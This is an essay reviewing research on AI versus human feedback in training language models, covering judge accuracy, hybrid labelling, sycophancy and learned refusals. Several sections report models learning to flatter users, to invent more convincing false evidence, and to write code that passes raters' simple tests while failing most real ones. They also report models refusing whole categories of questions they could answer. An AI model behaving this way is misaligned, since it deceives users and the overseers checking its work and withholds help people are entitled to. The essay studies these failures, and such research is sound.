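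Much of the benchmark decline seems to have had a different cause from the errors that annotators noticed. The trained model scored close to zero on HumanEval because it surrounded its code with explanations, despite being told not to, and the result would not run. At the checkpoint with the best average score, it had passed about 30% of the HumanEval problems. This fall alone lowers the four-test average by about 7.5 points, almost the whole drop. Annotators, who could read past the explanations, found the same share of code answers satisfactory as before. The model had become worse at following an instruction, but there is little sign that it had become worse at programming.

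The experiment has two further limits as evidence against AI feedback. Its judge, GPT-3.5, is very weak by current standards, and Li and colleagues didn't train a model on human labels, so they couldn't show that human feedback would have done better. Their annotators preferred the AI-feedback model's answers overall, even though they found fewer of them satisfactory, so training on the same people's preferences might have changed the model in a similar way.

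### Giving the judge a reference answer

Defenders of AI feedback can accept the Tencent result but blame the labels and argue that better ones would prevent the loss. Li and colleagues tested this themselves with a method they called hybrid reinforcement learning from AI feedback (HRLAIF). For maths and multiple-choice questions, they gave the labelling process the correct answer and divided the work into three stages.

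In the first stage, GPT-3.5 identified the final answer in each response for comparison with the correct one. The second stage sorted the responses into right and wrong and ranked every right response above every wrong one. In the third, GPT-3.5 compared the reasoning in the right responses, checking whether each step was correct. A pair of wrong responses counted as a tie and did not affect the reward model, because Li and colleagues doubted that the judge could rank them sensibly. For maths, a single prompt combined the stages and included an instruction to deduct three points for errors in the working.

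This raised label accuracy from 48% to 82% on multiple choice and from 56% to 80% on maths. The average cost of labelling all nine answers to a prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, while human annotators would have cost ¥6.3 per pair. Li and colleagues also added about 1,000 harmful prompts that the starting model had answered badly, pairing each bad answer with a harmless rewrite.

The resulting model had a satisfaction rate of 65.00%, compared with 62.92% for the starting model and 58.33% for the model trained with ordinary AI feedback. Its win rate over the starting model was 56.87%, almost as high as that of the model trained with ordinary AI feedback. After 360 steps, its benchmark average was 47.31, almost the same as at the start.

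The model gave 16 more satisfactory answers than the one trained with ordinary AI feedback, but the corrected labels may not have caused all of them. Four of the 16 were on multiple-choice questions, one was on safety and none were on maths. The other 11 were in categories that GPT-3.5 had labelled the same way as before. Li and colleagues suggest that better labels on some tasks keep the model more stable overall, which would also explain why its coding score held up. The difference could also be due to chance, because each category had so few prompts. Even with the corrected labels, the model got worse when training continued for longer, as the other model did. Li and colleagues expected that using GPT-4 as the judge would only partly solve this.

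In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied why a judge needs the right answer. They had six models answer 200 questions, of which 160 were new questions on business and finance that experts had helped to write and 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six models then judged the same answers, and the researchers measured how well their verdicts agreed with the analysts' on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

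With no reference answer, GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts was 0.46 on questions it could answer itself and 0.21 on questions it could not. On the questions it had got wrong, giving it its own answer as a reference raised agreement only to 0.24, while a reference written by a person raised it to 0.67. The gap was even wider when GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong answer with its own answer as the reference, with agreement of 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

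With a human reference, GPT-4o agreed with the analysts at least as well on the questions it had got wrong as on the ones it could answer, where agreement was 0.59. Its trouble with those questions was therefore mainly that it lacked the correct answer, not that they were harder for any judge to mark. With human references, even the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did with its own references.

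The same dependence can affect established benchmarks. MT-Bench gives judges reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for its maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference answer contains an arithmetic error that leads to an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line. A judge that relied on this reference would mark a correct answer wrong.

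Krumdick and colleagues did not train any models on these verdicts. If a developer did, the labels would be least reliable on the questions the judge could not answer, which are often the ones where a capable policy has most to learn. A judge that can answer most of the questions in a test may have a good average despite this problem.

A stronger model can write the reference in place of a person, if it gets the answer right. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models reference answers written by GPT-4o and measured how often the models' choices matched human ones on five datasets. Average agreement was 72.3% with a standard prompt and no reference, and only 74.0% with a reference but little guidance on using it. It rose to 79.1% with instructions to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that went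 beyond it. Tencent's instructions, by contrast, had listed detail among the qualities to reward.

Shi and colleagues then used references in training. They fine-tuned two small models on answers from DeepSeek-V3 and had each model judge its own new answers against DeepSeek-V3's. On average, these models scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models that had judged their own answers without references. But AI judges score both tests, so the gains don't show that the models' answers became more accurate. Developers using this method would also still have to find correct references for questions that no available model can answer.

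### Adding a small number of human labels

Developers can also try to correct an AI judge with human labels. Previous attempts at mixing AI and human labels gave disappointing results, but they mostly spread the human labels across the data without looking for the judge's mistakes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft asked people to label only the pairs that the AI had probably mislabelled.

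Xu and colleagues first had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the results. They then ranked the pairs by how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's chosen answer above the other one. Labels with a large gap were usually right, while those with a small or negative gap were much more likely to be wrong. People relabelled a batch of pairs from the bottom of the ranking, but the researchers reversed the labels with the most negative gaps without human review. They trained a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, repeating each human label to give it extra weight, and went through the process again.

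Xu and colleagues applied this method to Anthropic's dialogue data and to the Reddit summaries that Lee and colleagues also used. People needed to label 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. On held-out dialogue pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the final reward model, and on summaries from 78.8% to 88.0%. When the process ran for five rounds without human labels, accuracy barely changed. The dialogue figure is surprisingly high, since Lee and colleagues' reward model reached only 76.0% on helpful dialogue with human labels. Xu and colleagues' test labels may have been more consistent than ordinary human choices.

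They then trained policies with DPO on the different sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with those of the same SFT model.

| Source of labels | Win rate on dialogue | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

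On summaries, AI labels did almost as well as human labels, much as Lee and colleagues had found. But on dialogue, training on GPT-4o's labels did not improve on the SFT model, while training on human labels did. The targeted mixture beat both AI and human labels on each dataset. Xu and colleagues attribute its lead over human labels to their filtering, which removed noisy or contradictory pairs.

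This is good evidence that a few well-placed human labels can help more than many scattered ones. It is weaker evidence about whether they restore correctness, because the human labels recorded which answer people preferred and an AI judge scored the final comparison. If people favor polish as the AI does, their labels will not correct that bias.

The saving may also be harder to achieve when developers want to measure a model instead of training one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that uses a few trusted labels to correct many AI verdicts can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This doesn't contradict the findings at Microsoft. A reward model can learn useful preferences from labels that contain some errors, but an estimate of a model's accuracy has to allow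 for the judge's errors however many verdicts it includes.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale to build the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, using search engines and AI models, and AI judges labelled others using similar human-verified examples as a guide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also relabelled the human-verified pairs by several methods and counted how often each method's labels matched the originals.

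| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures are somewhat biased towards the mixed methods, because the reference labels also came from people working with AI tools. But the reward models trained on the data showed a similar pattern. In a small-scale trial, Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding pairs filtered by AI judges alone raised the average by only 0.1 points. In a longer comparison, eight rounds of AI filtering without human guidance brought the score to about 74, compared with 83 for the full method.

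Human judgement on its own didn't help much either. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Describing the task and the qualities to look for raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain reached 3.2 points when annotators also followed the full procedure, which required them to look up factual claims and have code run to see whether it worked. Most of the benefit came from giving annotators the means to check answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also concluded that AI models with such tools were more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and coding, where few of the annotators were experts.

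The finished reward models were much less easily misled by style. On the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more polished, the standard 8-billion-parameter version chose correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of the nine earlier models. A panel of all the AI models used for labelling did about as well overall, averaging 86.0 across seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for that reward model. On two benchmarks that test whether a judge can recognise correct answers, the panel scored 89.6 and 87.8, while the reward model scored 83.4 and 80.0. The panel would be far more expensive to run during training, but its results suggest that AI judges do not inevitably prefer polish to correctness.

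## The case that human feedback causes the same losses

People also overrate agreeable, confident and well-presented answers, so a model trained to win their approval could get worse in much the same way as one trained on an AI judge's labels. On this view, the damage comes from optimising an imperfect judgement, whether a person or an AI makes it, rather than from replacing human feedback. Even training on answer keys, which involves no opinion, can teach a model to refuse questions it should answer.

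Raters may prefer a worse answer because they enjoy being told they are right, or because they take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. They may also have three minutes to check something that needs an hour, or lack the training to check it at all.

### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics behind this position. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. They start from the formula for the best policy, which weights the starting model's answers by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$. Let $g$ be 1 for answers with some unwanted trait and 0 for the rest. Training then changes the share of answers with that trait by

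$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big(g,\,e^{r_\phi/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[e^{r_\phi/\beta}\big]}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to get higher values of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$. The formula contains the reward but not its source, so a bias towards agreement has the same effect whether people or an AI judge put it there.

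Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and each of those answers scores one point higher than any answer that corrects the mistake. Training raises that share to 40% if $\beta$ is 1 and to 65% if $\beta$ is 0.5. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% with a $\beta$ of 1, so a model that is sure of its facts has some protection. Even if the reward favors correction on average, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest under strong optimisation.

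Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

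Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports feedback from rules or models, which might avoid annotators' biases. But it supports AI feedback only if AI judges are less biased towards agreement than people are. The experiment can't show whether they are, because public reward models often learn from a mixture of human and AI labels.

### Flattery learned from human approval

Much of the evidence that training on human approval makes models flatter users goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But the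 effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to choose the more truthful answer.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues also optimised answers against a reward model that Anthropic had trained partly on human judgements and used to train Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they used the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of many answers, the chosen answers were less truthful than those it chose when the conversation included a user's request for the truth. The reward model could evidently identify truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

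Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' claims by validity before looking at which answers people preferred. The AI grader that did the sorting matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
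|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People often favored agreement most where it was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable answer led by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries to study differences in values. So human feedback can reward flattery, but how much depends on who the annotators are and what developers ask them to judge.

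Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes flattery worse, because someone whose prompt contains a mistake will probably make the same mistake when rating the answers. They have not tested this, and the three datasets differ in too many other ways to do so. But the idea gives developers a reason to be careful with ratings from ordinary users, who nearly always judge replies to their own messages. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again.

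### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

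The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

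OpenAI's offline tests of areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality had generally looked good before the release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that training had just rewarded. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy.

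Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The update had otherwise shown good results, and OpenAI released it despite these impressions because the users who had tried it responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

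This was hidden degradation in a product with 500 million weekly users, and human ratings probably contributed to it. It is weaker evidence against the paid, instructed labellers used in ordinary RLHF. OpenAI did not disclose whether the main reward, which had kept flattery down, came from people or models. The only warning before release came from people who had spent time with the model.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

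Raters can also approve a wrong answer because they have no time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more likely. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another of the same size wrote programs.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

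Paid raters, who earned more for correct judgments, then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
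|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness barely improved, and that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. The reading model had invented evidence before training, but afterwards the evidence it invented was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled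 raters far less often.

This evidence that ordinary human feedback teaches models to mislead is weaker than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task, which cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. The policy could not learn the right answer and the reward models could not be used to identify it, so training could reward only persuasive argument.

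Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld part of the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain models in the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

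Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check long texts either. Chandna's group objects that the published paper never mentioned it. The human ratings still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But they come from an extreme case in which the source of the reward couldn't check the answer. An AI judge in the same position would have had only the argument to judge by.

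### How firmly people hold their preferences

Labels also lose value if people have no firm preference to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a psychology experiment in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it.

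Participants did not report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the switch, this person praised the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure can easily mislead, because the switch came after the choice and so didn't affect the labels. In 34.5% of cases, the explanation still fitted the participant's original choice, so the participant may have noticed the switch without mentioning it, or simply remembered the first answer. In 21% the explanation clearly drew on the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Participants' choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign of weak preferences.

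Wu also tested fifteen AI judges on 200 pairs of answers each. After a judge had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine judges accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the judges could still see their earlier replies. When those replies contained the choice without reasons, four judges accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

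Open pressure changed the judges' choices far more often. When Wu described the judge's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time. A judge that labels each pair only once never faces this pressure, but the result suggests that AI judges can be as sycophantic as the models that people accuse of flattery.

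Wu tested how unreliable labels affect training by randomly swapping a share of the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and training two small reward models on the result. The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy fell much less. The smaller model lost 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the narrower reward gap.

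A smaller gap can leave the ranking unchanged, though. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, 68% will favor A. The difference in reward that best fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward. Random errors mostly shrink differences in reward without reversing them, and a lower $\beta$ can make up for some of the shrinkage.

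The ranking disappears only when swaps reach 50% and the labels contain no information. Using a reward model trained on such labels to pick the best of 64 answers brought no improvement, as measured by a reward model trained on the original labels, even though the faulty model's own scores kept rising. Its scores also tended to rise with answer length, so a preference for long answers need not come from the labels. Errors did more harm when they were not random. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People probably make more mistakes on close pairs.

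### When experts disagree

Better-qualified raters would solve some of these problems, but experts may apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, had written the answers. The psychiatrists practised with the scales for 90 minutes, then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

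The psychiatrists' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference was only about 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale.

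The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether answers made the limits of an AI system clear enough. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When this psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave it a 2. A model trained on the average score of 3 would follow a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

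Disagreement of this kind might do less damage in ordinary RLHF, where labellers compare answers. A rater who gives almost everything a 2 is strict but expresses hardly any preference between answers. Low agreement can also mean that the answers are similar in quality. Jafari and colleagues did not train a model or ask an AI judge to rate the same answers. An AI judge might have been more consistent, but only by applying one standard throughout. Whoever wrote its instructions would have chosen among the standards that the psychiatrists disagreed about.

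### The reply from defenders of human feedback

Defenders of human feedback can accept all of these faults and still argue that people are a better source of reward. Many people with different backgrounds will make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while one AI judge repeats the same mistake across a million labels. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment partly support this, since their different groups of people rewarded flattery to very different degrees. A developer who consults several experts can also discover that they disagree.

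However, mistakes that raters share don't cancel out. Enough raters favor agreement that the preference shows up in the totals for all three preference datasets, and raters who have to work quickly also share mistakes caused by lack of time.

Defenders can also argue that language models are meant to serve people, so people's preferences help define a good answer. This is convincing for matters such as tone, layout and how much to explain. If users like a warmer style, a judge that scores it lower is wrong about those users, although people's taste for familiar text may have its own drawbacks. The argument doesn't apply to facts, because a false answer serves users badly even if they prefer it. People's immediate approval also doesn't always match what they want over time, a distinction OpenAI drew after withdrawing its update.

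### Which experiments compare the two sources

Most of this evidence shows that human feedback is flawed, but not that it is as flawed as AI feedback. Sharma, Tong and colleagues; Wen and colleagues; Jafari and colleagues; and OpenAI had no comparison group of models or labels that differed only in using AI feedback. Wu tested both people and AI judges, but on different tasks, and trained reward models only on human labels.

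Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by measuring human and AI feedback with the same grader. To test AI feedback, they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a judge whose instructions stressed 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed especially likely to make a judge favor flattery. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. This shows that AI feedback can teach flattery too, but they did not train a matching model on human labels, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the preferences they found in human data.

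The direct evidence from the matched comparisons is mixed. The side effects that Lee and colleagues saw in summaries appeared with both kinds of feedback, as one would expect if optimisation itself caused them. But AI feedback did better on harmlessness in their study, and human labels did better on dialogue in the Microsoft experiment, so the source of the feedback can matter in either direction. None of these comparisons measured flattery or whether wrong answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues had planned to study whether AI feedback makes wrong answers more convincing by running Wen and colleagues' experiment with it, but examined the faults in that experiment instead.

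## Which of a judge's mistakes spread to new questions

When a judge rewards a wrong answer, the model may memorise that answer to that question. It may also learn a habit that affects its answers to questions the judge never saw. Supporters of AI feedback accept that AI labels contain many errors, so their case is strongest if most errors affect only the training questions. Critics expect the errors to become habits. People who blame optimisation itself expect the same errors to produce the same habits, whether humans or AI supplied the labels.

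### An experiment with answers and refusals

Yue and Vance (2026) report the most detailed test in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above 50%. Each run used 750 training questions from one of three public sets (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and about 750 others for testing. The model answered each training question eight times, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

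The runs differed mainly in the grader that supplied the reward. One grader was an answer key. Five were open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which were given the question and the proposed answer but no reference answer. Yue and Vance asked each judge whether the answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. They also used a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), a judge that was given the reference answer, and artificial graders whose mistakes they had placed by hand.

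With a score threshold of 0.5, the open judges accepted 18–55% of the wrong answers on PopQA. Models trained this way rarely learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. In some runs they used a more lenient setting, at which the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

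A strict threshold has an unavoidable cost. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and a grader accepts only a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$1-\frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right before training. A judge that accepted 35% therefore had to reject about 58% of the right answers, even if it never accepted a wrong one. The judge's opinions determine which right answers it rejects.

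### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the 35% setting, a judge built on Qwen3.5 9B rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, even though it gave that answer a 96% probability of being correct, because its threshold for accepting an answer was about 98%.

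Yue and Vance then asked the trained model for the capitals of 270 former states that had not appeared in training. Before training, Llama had known 187 of them. After training, it refused to give 98% of those 187, including the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had previously answered correctly 32 times out of 32. It refused only 1% of the present-day capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly gave 94% of the capitals it had refused, which suggests that training had left most of the knowledge in place and changed whether the model would use it.

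Strictness alone explains part of the loss. Some Llama models were trained with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random. These models refused equally often overall, and they refused about half of the questions about former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve training answers, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo, and changed only its verdicts on those twelve.

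| Former-state training answers rejected | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Llama | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test on Llama with the more lenient setting. The model refused 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals it had known when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Yet its overall refusal rate on new PopQA questions was 8% with the twelve accepted and 6% with them rejected, so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed the loss. The model's average reward, scored by the answer key, fell by less than three points out of 100.

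With real judges at this setting, Llama's losses were less consistent. It lost an average of 42% of the former-state capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, but single runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With two other judges, it lost only 3% and 7%.

Strict judges also produced models more extreme than themselves. One judge, based on OLMo 2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model it trained refused 89% and 5%, respectively. The reward scheme may help explain this. A model that can recognise a kind of question, but can't predict the verdict on each answer, gets the most reward by always answering the kinds where answers are accepted more than half the time and always refusing the rest. The OLMo judge accepted fewer than half of the correct answers about former states (16%) and more than half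 of those about present-day ones (54%). This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and Vance found that a simple rule based on expected reward didn't account for the differences between judges.

As well as right answers about capitals, the judges had rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", so Yue and Vance tested the trained models on 2,569 new PopQA questions. Llama models trained with strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had reliably answered correctly. The refusal rate was 42% after training with random rejections of similar strictness and 3% after training with the answer key.

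### Why single answers stay and forms spread

To compare errors, Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0% means the error had no effect on new questions, and 100% means it affected them as much as the training questions.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewarded wrong answers chosen without any pattern | 1% |
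| Rejected right answers on a random half of the questions of each kind | 4% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges would not | 9% |
| Rejected right answers that a strict judge doubted | 17–27% |
| Rewarded long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

A judge's mistake can spread to a new question only through something the model can recognise in that question, because the judge isn't there when the model answers it. Learning the wrong director for one film doesn't help the model choose a director for another. But if it learns to be doubtful about former states, it can apply that doubt whenever a question mentions one, and if it learns to give long answers, it can do so for any question.

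Models memorised a wrong answer mainly when they saw the same question again and the judge rewarded the mistake again. Refusals spread about as much whether the model saw 3,840 questions once or 750 questions about five times. A developer who never repeats a training question would probably avoid most memorised errors, but the model could still learn to refuse a whole category of questions.

It can be useful when the form of an answer spreads to new questions. After Llama was trained on NQ-open with the OLMo judge, its answers were about twice as long, and it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions it had got wrong before training. But in an extreme case, a smaller model trained without the penalty for drifting from its starting point answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge had accepted it.

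Polish is also a matter of form, so these results support part of the critics' case. A judge's error about one fact should do little damage on other questions, while its preference for confident or detailed answers could affect almost everything the model writes. However, Yue and Vance tested only length directly, and the answers in their tests were at most a sentence or two.

A grader's correct judgements about single answers barely spread to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained one, which followed a rule of sampling 32 answers to each question and refusing the questions where the samples agreed least. When both refused equally often, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average, on a scale where 100 means every answer is right. Models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the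 judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 above. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer per hundred new questions. Training had mainly taught the models to detect their own uncertainty without sampling 32 answers.

### Why a panel fails and the model's own vote works

Combining judges removes mistakes that they make independently, but these judges often rejected the same right answers. When a strict judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time. This fits wider evidence that models from different developers make similar mistakes. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers about former states. After training on the vote's verdicts, Llama refused to give 95% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused to give 85%.

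The panel was better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but that did not protect the category. A more lenient panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, though Yue and Vance did not train a model with one.

They had more success without any judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know." Across six combinations of model and question set, models trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The models trained without a judge refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals.

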